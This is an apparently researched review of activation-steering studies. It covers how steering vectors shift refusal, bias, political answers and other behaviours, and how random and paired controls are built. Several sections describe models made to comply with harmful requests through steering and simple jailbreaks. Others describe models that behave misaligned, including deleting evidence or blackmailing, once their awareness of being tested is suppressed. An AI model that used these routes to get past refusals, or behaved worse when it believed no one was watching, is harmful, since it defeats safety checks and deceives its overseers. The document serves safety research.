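The 2025 preprint of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported harmful compliance rates of 2% to 27% with random vectors, and rates 2 to 4 points higher with SAE features. The 2026 version, for the machine learning conference ICLR, reports 1% to 13% with random vectors and calls the potential of SAE features comparable. The most likely reason for the change is lower steering strength. In the later version's test with the bomb request, even SAE features made Llama comply only 1% of the time at a strength of 0.75, compared with 18% for random vectors at a strength of 2. Restricting the main test to strengths that preserve MMLU accuracy would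 therefore remove the highest rates. The lower figures are also more useful, since few people would deploy a model at a strength that visibly damages it.

It is less certain that SAE features are no worse than random vectors. In the test with the bomb request, which used the same layer and strength for both, SAE features scored 1 to 4 points higher. The main test steered with random vectors at layer 16 and with SAE features at layer 19, the only layer for which Korznikov and colleagues had an SAE. Random vectors have less effect in later layers, so they might have scored below 4.6% at layer 19. Rerunning the main test with random vectors at layer 19 would settle the question.

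### Why random directions often seem harmless

Other studies found that random vectors have almost no effect. Raj tested 109 combinations of model, behavior and settings, comparing the real vector in each with 20 random vectors of the same length. The real vectors changed the target behavior by 0.124 on average and the random ones by 0.001. The effects of vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched for disruption also averaged close to zero. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors left an overall quality score at 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

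Most of these results concern the target behavior, so they don't contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues. There is no reason to expect a random vector to produce more analogies, but it can still disrupt a refusal.

The way researchers average also matters. A random vector and its reverse are equally likely draws, and for small pushes their effects on a two-way measure are roughly opposite. The average over many random vectors is then close to zero even if each one has a considerable effect. *GEMS* is an example: its random vectors averaged 48%, very close to the 50% that a neutral vector would give, although individual results ranged from 10% to 76%. Harmful compliance starts at zero in the models that Korznikov and colleagues tested and can only rise, so nothing cancels. To detect effects that an average hides, researchers can report the spread of the random results. Raj's real vectors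 beat the 97.5th percentile of the length-matched random vectors in 72.5% of the settings, so in more than a quarter they did not clearly stand out. (With 20 random vectors per setting, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and Raj accordingly treats these comparisons as descriptive.)

The strength of the push also explains part of the difference. Small pushes tend to have little effect on a model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step toward random points drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output changed slowly at first, then sharply. Researchers call the range of slow change an activation plateau. At the strengths in the main test of *The Rogue Scalpel*, a perpendicular push turns an activation by 27 to 37 degrees, which may well be past the plateau.

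Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the plateau also depends on direction. In six models, they rotated activations at an early layer while keeping the norm fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Directions made from contrasting texts, such as those for gender or wealth, left the plateau sooner than mixtures of two such directions. They describe the response to a push v as a function of

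w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + …

where each f is a concept direction and each w its weight. With p = 2 and equal weights, only the total length of the push counts. They measured p at about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. At p = 2.3, a push spread evenly over n perpendicular concept directions has to be n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long to have the same effect as a push along one of them. For two directions that is only 1.05 times. If the formula held for 4,096 directions with equal weights, it would be 1.7 times. That is a large extrapolation from experiments with pairs, but it gives a plausible reason why Gaussian vectors do less than concept vectors of equal length, and why a Gaussian control may understate what an ordinary steering vector would do.

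A random control sometimes changes activations much less than it appears to. *Angular Steering* (2025) controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When both directions that define the plane were random, steering had little or no effect in five of six models. But a rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies in the plane. In 4,096 dimensions, a random plane typically contains about √(2/4096), or 2%, of an activation's length, so even a half turn moves the activation by only about 4% of its norm. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of plane matters for this method, but not that refusal persists under a random change of ordinary size.

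### Controls in tests for misaligned behavior

AI companies also use steering to test their own models, and their conclusions depend heavily on the control. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in 2025, examined whether the model behaved well partly because it recognized it was being tested. The tests used 100 scenarios that tempt a model into misbehavior such as deleting evidence. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and it remarked in over 80% of cases that the scenario looked like a test.

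They then subtracted vectors related to this awareness, such as an SAE feature for "fake or suspicious content". All the vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as these vectors. The random features produced no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of testing by less. A classifier removed garbled transcripts, which served the same purpose as counting incoherent answers as safe.

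This is good evidence that the misbehavior did not come from the size of the change to the activations alone. But with ten random features, the p-value for any single vector can't be below 0.09, although several of the real vectors had an effect and none of the random ones did. The random features were also a matched control only for the SAE features, because Anthropic did not standardize the lengths of the four vectors made from pairs of contrasting sentences.

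Steering vectors made from sentence pairs need their own control, made from unrelated pairs. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that they also made control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as one in which a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in the first sentence and on the top shelf in the second. The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to reduce the model's awareness of being tested.

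Steering along the book vector toward the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to no blackmail and to frequent remarks that the scenario was a test. General damage is a poor explanation, because steering at equal strength had opposite effects depending on the direction. The vector came from a single pair of sentences, so no averaging cancelled accidental differences between them, and the researchers added it at every layer at once. Some accidental part of the vector may have affected how GLM-5 interpreted the scenario.

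The control features were neutral in Claude, but at least one unrelated sentence pair had an effect in GLM-5. The two experiments differ in model, scenario and type of vector, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results. For sentence pairs, the safer control is to process a few dozen unrelated pairs in exactly the same way as the real one and use the p-value above to see how the real pair ranks among them.

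## Checking behaviors the vector was not meant to change

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors can help explain a side effect only after someone has measured it. If researchers steer a model toward cheerfulness and test only its fluency and MMLU score, they won't find out that it also flatters users more, no matter how many random vectors they try. Researchers can't test every behavior, so the side effects a study can find depend largely on which tests it includes.

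### Choosing what to test

The first behaviors to check are those closely related to the target, because a vector for one concept probably overlaps most with similar concepts. For a vector meant to reduce gender bias, these include bias about age, disability and religion. Every test should also include safety-relevant traits such as refusal, sycophancy and inventing facts, even if they seem unrelated to the target, because small changes in them can do harm. *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors made for harmless purposes, such as following an output format, made models easier to jailbreak. Testing a few behaviors further from the target, such as political opinions, can reveal unexpected links.

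*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) divides the tests differently, checking whether a steered model keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests, and stays safe when attackers write prompts to defeat its safeguards. Testing only plain harmful requests isn't enough, because a steered model may refuse a plain request but comply with a disguised one.

The prompts must also give each behavior a chance to appear. A model can't show sycophancy if no user in the test states an opinion. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which covers 67 behaviors, therefore uses six sets of prompts, including ambiguous requests and borderline harmful ones.

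A fixed list of behaviors will still miss some unexpected changes. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a search that needs no list. It groups prompts by topic and has the original and the modified model answer each one in free text. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then scores how well new answers fit that description, without being told which model wrote them. The method accepts a difference only if these scores separate the two models after a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%.

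To check the method, Pope and colleagues told a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the search on prompts about the other 35. The search identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the topics were enough to reveal it. They then applied the search to models changed by training or editing. They did not apply it to steered models, but it should work for them too because it needs only two sets of answers. Free text also has an advantage over yes-or-no questions, since two models may both say "yes" but justify it differently.

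### Telling spillover from general damage

If a steered model agrees less often with left-leaning statements, the vector may have changed its political answers, or the model may have stopped giving valid answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SteeringSafety*, where they had models choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Across their standard steering runs, Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a valid answer 67% of the time and Gemma 2 2B failed 35% of the time, but Qwen 2.5 7B almost always gave one.

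If a model prefers the left-leaning statement 80% of the time but leaves two thirds of the questions unanswered, it picks that statement on only 27% of all questions. This looks like a large shift to the right, although the model's preference hasn't changed. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. That solves the scoring problem but hides that a user would often get no usable answer.

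Guessing is harder to notice because every answer is valid. On questions with two options, it pulls any score toward 50%. A rise from 25% to 45% could therefore come from a change of opinion or from random guessing, but guessing alone would not explain a rise to 75%. Asking each question several times helps distinguish the two, because a model with a changed opinion should mostly repeat the same answer.

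Spillover should also appear at strengths where fluency and test scores hold up, and the random-direction and reversed-vector controls can help confirm it.

Averaging can hide spillover even when each measurement is sound, because a rise of 10 points in one behavior and a fall of 10 in another average to zero. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning. The researchers trained models to better represent the five demographic profiles they had represented worst, then measured bias on 58 other profiles. On average, the training appeared safe. But in the Polish model Bielik, measured bias for the profile of a Chinese man over 65 rose by 251%. The five worst profiles were all American before training and all elderly and Chinese afterwards.

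### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early systematic test of spillover from steering. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, and ran the same evaluations for every feature, whether or not they matched its label. The evaluations were MMLU, a set of medical research questions, BBQ (a benchmark for nine kinds of social bias), and opinion questions about abortion and immigration.

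Anthropic's researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results on the medical questions were similar. Because the features shared this range, the researchers could look for unintended changes in behavior where general capability loss was small. The shared range also fits the finding by Soo and colleagues that accuracy depends more on the size of the change to the activations than on how the vector was made. However, Anthropic's steering factor is not a fraction of the activation norm, so the range can't be applied to other models.

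Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example of steering with a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness". When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, which is outside the usable range, it wrote about elementary school teachers instead.

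Raising this feature from −5 to 5 increased the BBQ score for gender bias by 10%, possibly because gender influenced the model's answers too much. The same change increased the score for age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age bias.

The political results were more surprising. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Anyone who picked features by their labels would have used the immigration feature to influence answers about immigration, and might not have tested the abortion feature's stronger effect on them.

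Guessing could account for some of these shifts. A feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality, but a model choosing at random would also score 50%. Stable MMLU scores are evidence against a general breakdown, but they don't show that the model still answered opinion questions consistently. The researchers sampled ten answers to every question, so they could check whether the steered model repeated one answer or split evenly between the two. They reported no control that steered with random directions. They also steered the question as well as the answer, so the features may have changed how the model read the question.

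Some of the broad effects were beneficial. Steering with features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on the benchmark.

### Effects across nine areas of safety

*SteeringSafety* is a much broader test, with 18 datasets in nine areas. Siu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, invent fewer facts or show less bias. They measured those behaviors as well as reasoning, honesty, moral judgment, political views and four social behaviors: sycophancy, favoring certain brands, claiming human traits and encouraging users to become attached to the model.

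The researchers compared five methods. Three add a vector. One of these is CAA, another uses the direction along which activations vary most, and the third uses the direction along which differences between random pairs of activations vary most. The other two methods compute a mean-difference vector and change the part of the activation that lies along it. One removes that part, and the other resets it to its average level on the examples without the behavior. For each method, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best on the target, excluding settings that changed the model's output probabilities too much on harmless instructions.

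They call the total change in untargeted behaviors entanglement:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over all untargeted datasets )

Squaring keeps rises and falls from canceling out, but the measure doesn't show how the changes are distributed. If one of 16 scores drops by 40 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all 16 had changed by 10. The measure also counts improvements, so the researchers separately calculated how much of the squared change was harmful. The table shows the largest effects, averaged over models and methods, and includes reasoning for comparison. Its moral judgment category excludes political views, which have no harmful direction.

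| Steering goal | Behavior measured | Entanglement (points) | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | Social behaviors | 12.9 | 99% |
| Less refusal | Moral judgment | 9.7 | 92% |
| Fewer invented facts | Moral judgment | 6.9 | 90% |
| Less refusal | Honesty | 6.6 | 30% |
| Fewer invented facts | Social behaviors | 4.2 | 62% |
| Less bias | Social behaviors | 3.7 | 67% |
| Any of the three | Reasoning | 0.8 to 1.1 | 85% to 93% |

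Individual results were far more extreme. One social behavior worsened by 76%, and steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Harmful changes made up 60% of the scores that changed but 84% of the squared change, so they were larger on average as well as more common.

The refusal results mostly describe erasing a direction rather than adding a vector. In the tests used to choose settings, the two erasing methods got models to answer between 54% and 80% of harmful requests, while the three adding methods never got above 7%. Because the adding methods barely suppressed refusal, their results provide little evidence about how suppressing it affects other behaviors.

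The low figure for reasoning may understate the damage, because models had to answer with a single token. Steering can do more damage when a model writes out its steps, as O'Brien and colleagues found with school math. The figures for social behaviors are rougher, because each rests on about 110 prompts and an LLM judge that agreed only moderately well with people. Random variation also inflates measured entanglement, because the measure squares each change, so increases and decreases can't cancel out.

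Steering toward the same goal had different side effects in different models. Steering against contradictions of the source text, one type of invented fact, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all the steering against invented facts, the political shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. Side effects also depended on the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against invented facts that the source text doesn't cover, one method that adds a vector also reduced contradictions of the source, while CAA made them more common. Finding no side effects from one vector in one model is therefore weak evidence that there will be none with another vector for the same goal, or in another model.

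### When a bias score hides the wrong change

A vector can appear to improve its target score by changing something else. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models to reduce social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Aggregate scores hid this difference.

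Steering can make a model seem much less biased even when it writes as many stereotypes as before. In an invented example, a model completes 100 sentences, 50 with a stereotype, 30 with its opposite and 20 with something unrelated. Steering then replaces 18 of the unrelated completions with the opposite of the stereotype. The stereotyped share of relevant completions falls from 50 of 80 (62.5%) to 50 of 98 (51%). Reporting the three counts separately would show that the number of stereotypes had not changed.

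Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations cluster in fewer directions, which would increase the overlap between unrelated behaviors. Whatever the explanation, the result matters in practice because most deployed models are fine-tuned. A vector that works without side effects in a pretrained model needs to be tested again after fine-tuning.

### A vector from insecure code

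Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou et al., 2026) tested whether a steering vector can do the same.

They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Then they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added three times this average to the original model's activations in four layers, while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens. They repeated the experiment with five other models. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 313 harmful requests, counting only answers that a judge rated above 50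 out of 100 for coherence.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steered models did worse than the fine-tuned models from which the vectors came. However, the researchers tripled the average difference before adding it, so this result doesn't show that steering is inherently more dangerous. The harmful answers from the steered 27-billion-parameter model contained much less unnecessary code than those from its fine-tuned version, so a reader would have less reason to suspect that the vector came from programming data.

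A separate test at different layers shows why coherence has to be measured alongside harm. At a steering strength of 2.5, the 27-billion-parameter model gave coherent harmful answers to 37.4% of requests. The rate fell to 12.8% at a strength of 3 and to zero at 5 because the model gave fewer coherent answers, not because it had become safer. At 3, only 63 of its 313 answers were coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent.

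As a control, Cao, Lou and colleagues made a vector in the same way from secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the answers were coherent. This suggests that the content of the insecure code matters, not just the use of programming data. However, they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so if training on secure code changed the activations less, its vector also steered the model less strongly.

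It is also unclear whether these results are emergent misalignment in the usual sense. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harm while giving disturbing answers to ordinary open-ended questions. These tests used direct harmful requests, so they mainly show that a vector from a coding task weakened refusal. Cao, Lou and colleagues cite a closer match, a 2025 experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan in which vectors for writing vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

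### Three possible causes

The model may have learned to link the two concepts from its training text, where opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration probably often occur together. The link may also be an accident of how the model stores concepts. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition, in which concepts share overlapping directions, could explain their results.

Another possible explanation is that the examples used to make the vector differed in more than the intended concept. This is a serious concern with the insecure-code vector, because it contains every consistent change that fine-tuning made, perhaps including a general willingness to help with harmful tasks. This explanation can't account for the spillover in Anthropic's study in the same way, because SAE features don't come from pairs of contrasting examples.

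SAE features have a different weakness, since their labels may be wrong. Anthropic used automated methods to label features according to the texts that activate them. A feature called "Gender bias awareness" might really respond to stereotypes of many kinds, which would make its effect on age bias unsurprising. Even an accurate description of what activates a feature doesn't show what amplifying it will do.

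To test whether a side effect comes from the examples, researchers can make several vectors for the same concept from independent sets of examples, with different topics and wording. If the target effect stays the same but the side effect appears with only some of the sets, the examples are probably the cause. A side effect that appears with every set is more likely to come from a link in the model between the concept and the unintended behavior, unless all the sets share the same flaw.

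Researchers can test a doubtful label by using it to make predictions. If the anti-abortion feature represents conservative politics in general, amplifying it should also shift answers about taxes and gun control. Those answers should change much less if the feature represents only abortion. Researchers should write down the predictions before running the test, because it is easy to invent a broader label afterward that fits any results.

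To test whether overlapping directions cause a side effect, researchers need a separate vector for the affected behavior. They can remove the steering vector's component along this second vector, restore the original length and steer again. If the side effect disappears and the target effect remains, overlap at that layer was probably the cause. If the side effect persists, the second vector may be inaccurate, or later layers may connect the concepts even when their directions don't overlap. None of the studies above ran all these tests on the same side effect, so the cause of most known spillover is still uncertain.

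### Prompts cause spillover too

Changing a model's behavior with a prompt can also have side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) had models rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty and found that the models also changed the formality without being asked to. Larger and newer models still had these side effects.

Anthropic made a preliminary comparison with its own steering results. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet prompts describing five views on abortion, then asked it the questions about both abortion and immigration. Durmus and colleagues report these results:

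| View on abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly supports abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally supports abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally opposes abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly opposes abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

None of these prompts mentioned immigration, and no steering vector was used. The results therefore support the idea that the model links abortion and immigration, which could explain the anti-abortion feature's effect without assuming that its label is wrong.

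Anthropic concludes that prompting and steering had comparable side effects, but the result depends on which prompts are used. Switching the prompt from general support for abortion rights to general opposition changed the abortion answers by 70 points and the immigration answers by 35, so the spillover was half as large as the intended effect. Switching between the two strong views changed the abortion answers by 55 points and the immigration answers by 8, a spillover of about one seventh. Steering with the feature changed them by 50 and 21.6 points, a spillover of a little over two fifths.

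Some of these shifts may again reflect guessing. When the prompts instead described a balanced, cautious or strongly negative view of immigration, the share of anti-abortion answers was between 50% and 52%.

A fairer comparison would match the two methods on their intended effect. Researchers could choose a prompt and a steering strength that each raise anti-abortion answers by 30 points, then compare the changes in immigration answers and in several less related behaviors.

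## Testing whether steering weakens refusal

Three studies from 2026 measured how refusal changes under steering vectors meant for ordinary purposes, such as changing a personality trait, formatting answers or reducing needless refusals. All three found vectors that weakened refusal, often much more under attack than on plain requests.

### Two rates and two sets of prompts

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but a false refusal rate of 100%. *PatchBench* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when it added a refusal vector on every prompt. Models refused harmful requests at high rates but did noticeably worse on harmless ones.

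The harmless prompts should be of two kinds. Ordinary instructions, such as those in the Alpaca collection, show whether the model still helps typical users. Requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, are more likely to reveal a small rise in caution. XSTest, which pairs safe prompts of this second kind with similarly worded unsafe ones, is a suitable benchmark.

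The harmful prompts should also be of two kinds, plain requests and the same requests inside a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are fixed texts that fit around any request. Others come from programs that keep rewriting the request in response to the model's replies. These programs have to run against the steered model, because the prompts they find for the unsteered model may not be the most effective ones against the steered model.

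### Judging the answers

Strong steering produces some answers that are neither harmful nor refusals because they make no sense. In their safety audit, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible, and left the last group out of the rate:

harmful compliance rate = jailbroken answers ÷ (all answers − incomprehensible answers)

Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers, 30 safe ones and 50 incoherent ones. This formula gives a rate of 40%, which is the harmful share of the coherent answers. Counting incoherent answers as safe, as Korznikov and colleagues did in their experiments with random vectors, gives 20%, which is the

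harmful share of all the answers a user would get. The choice hardly affected the audit, because incoherent answers made up less than 5% of nearly every set of results. Reporting all three counts is generally safest.

Refusals can be hard to recognize. A common shortcut is to search for stock phrases, and *INSEP* (2026) looks for 23 of them in the first 150 characters. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), such rules are inadequate for soft refusals, partial help, and answers that open with a warning and then comply. Trained classifiers can also disagree with each other. *Steering Externalities* used two on responses to harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark: a small general-purpose refusal detector and a larger model trained for that benchmark. The table shows the share of requests refused.

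| Model | Steering | Small detector | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 85% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | Toward compliance | 79% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | Toward JSON output | 75% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Toward compliance | 11% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | Toward JSON output | 23% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | Toward compliance | 53% | 68% |
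| Gemma 7B | Toward JSON output | 70% | 85% |

Refusal fell every time under steering according to both detectors, but the size of the drop differed. For Llama 3 with the compliance vector, it was 14 points with one detector and 56 with the other. Refusal rates should therefore be compared only when they come from the same detector, and someone should check a sample of its labels by hand.

An answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful or useful. *INSEP* uses one judge to assess whether an answer refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request, and a separate classifier to score harm. For harmless prompts, *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports "useful compliance", which counts an answer only if it helps and doesn't refuse. The definition of "attack success rate" also needs checking, because in *What Drives Representation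 Steering?* (2026) it means the share of answers that bypass refusal, even when the prompts are harmless.

### Vectors for ordinary traits

For each of six chat models, Li and colleagues made nine mean-difference vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. None of the traits is explicitly about refusal. They steered one layer at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests, first plainly and then with two simple fixed-text jailbreaks. One jailbreak tells the model to begin its answer cooperatively, and the other discourages refusal language.

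Depending on the vector, the harmful compliance rate rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. The averages were much smaller. The table shows the average size of the change in points, ignoring its sign, across all vectors and multipliers.

| Model | Plain requests | Cooperative-opening jailbreak | Refusal-language jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
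| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

On plain requests, steering changed every model's results by only a few points on average. Under the jailbreaks, it changed the results of the three larger Qwen models far more. Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more susceptible. That may be right, but they used the same multipliers for every model without relating the vectors' length to the activation norm, so the larger models may have been steered more strongly.

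The rise from 4% to 42% that the "Self-Awareness" vector caused in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is exceptional for plain requests. Adding a simple jailbreak brought the rate to 80%. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), steered this model with vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). At a multiplier of 1.5, harmful compliance on plain requests rose by 5.2 points. That figure appears to be an average over the three vectors. If so, self-awareness can't have added much more than 16 points, because the rate started too close to zero for the other two vectors to lower it much. The follow-up used a different judge, so the earlier 38-point rise may depend on details of the setup.

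The follow-up confirms that steering has a larger effect under attack. With the same model and multiplier, the rise was 47.7 points under the jailbreak that steering helped most. At a multiplier of 0.5, the rise was 0.6 points on plain requests and 10.2 points under that jailbreak. Testing only plain requests at the lower multiplier would have made the vectors look safe.

In the original audit, reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on harmful compliance, which is evidence against general damage. But in Llama 3.1 8B, which only the follow-up tested, adding the vectors at full strength raised harmful compliance under all six jailbreaks, by 14 to 37 points, and subtracting them raised it under five of the six, by 4 to 24 points.

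### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute this to the vectors happening to point partly along or against the refusal direction. Adding such a vector v moves activations along the refusal direction in proportion to its length ‖v‖ and its cosine with that direction. If the cosine is negative, adding v makes the activation less like one that leads to refusal. The vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness had negative cosines and generally raised harmful compliance, while those for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AIs had positive cosines and lowered it.

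To test this more precisely, they calculated the change in harmful compliance per unit of multiplier for each vector:

safety effect = (rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5) ÷ 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts this effect from the cosine. R² is the share of the variation in the effect between vectors that the line accounts for.

| Model | Plain requests | Cooperative-opening jailbreak | Refusal-language jailbreak |
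|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The main result uses the cooperative-opening jailbreak, for which R² was at least 0.85 in five of the six models. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no relationship, but steering changed its rate by only 1.4 points on average under that jailbreak, so there was almost no change to predict. In the other two conditions, the cosine predicted this model's results fairly well.

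The fitted line was also steeper in larger models. A 0.1 difference in cosine between two vectors corresponded to a difference of about 12.5 points of harmful compliance per unit of multiplier in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 19 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more sensitive to the refusal direction. But the regression includes only the cosine, and the shift also depends on the vector's length, ‖v‖, so longer vectors in the larger models would produce the same pattern.

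Each line is fitted to only nine points. For a correlation of −0.93 from nine vectors, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.70 to −0.99, so the true R² could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.97. This interval also assumes that the nine traits are a random sample, but the researchers picked them. The cosines fell into two groups, one positive and one negative. A line through two clusters can have a high R² just because the clusters differ, even if the cosine predicts little of the variation within each. The results from the six models are not independent confirmations either, since all six were tested on the same traits and four belong to one family.

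The regression is good evidence that, among vectors like these, those pointing against the refusal direction tend to weaken refusal. But a new vector with a cosine near zero may still be unsafe. Random vectors are almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, and Korznikov and colleagues used them to raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Overlap with the refusal direction also seems to be only part of the cause, since removing it from the vectors reduced the average shift by 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

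### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

*Steering Externalities* considers a developer who steers a model to make it more useful, and an attacker who can only send it prompts. The researchers made two vectors from harmless data for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

The compliance vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired once with the start of a refusal and once with the start of a helpful answer. It was the main direction separating the two, and it was added toward helpfulness in nine layers. The JSON vector was the average difference between requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. It was applied in one layer, with its strength adjusted at each token so that the activation reached the level typical of requests with the instruction.

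As intended, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless instructions from 18% to 1% in Gemma and from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON output by 6 to 13 points. But both also made the models answer more of the 400 harmful requests in the benchmark HarmBench. The compliance vector raised Llama 3's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

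The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result, because the compliance vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, and its training data included nothing to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with refusal, so its effect is better evidence that steering can weaken refusal by accident. A later version of *Steering Externalities*, for the machine learning conference ICML, reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning weaken refusal in a similar way.

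The researchers also describe steering as a force multiplier for jailbreaks. Under an automated attack, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers was 77% without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Combining steering with an attack gave the highest rates, but steering didn't always add more under attack than on plain requests. In Llama 3, the compliance vector added 20 points under the same attack, from 73% to 93%, which was less than it added on plain requests. Under two other attacks on Llama 2, steering added 4 to 14 points, but each attack was tested on only 50 requests, so those increases represent two to seven extra harmful answers.

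The proposed explanation starts from the order in which a model writes. The probability of an answer is the product of two parts:

P(answer | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(remaining tokens | request and first k tokens)

According to earlier research on "shallow" safety alignment, safety training mainly changes the first part of a model's answer, and the model usually continues as it began, whether by refusing or by helping. If so, steering can weaken refusal by changing only the opening. For example, if a model begins 5% of its answers to harmful requests cooperatively, and 85% of those answers turn out harmful, its harmful compliance rate is about 4%. If steering raises the share of cooperative openings to 45% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to about 38%.

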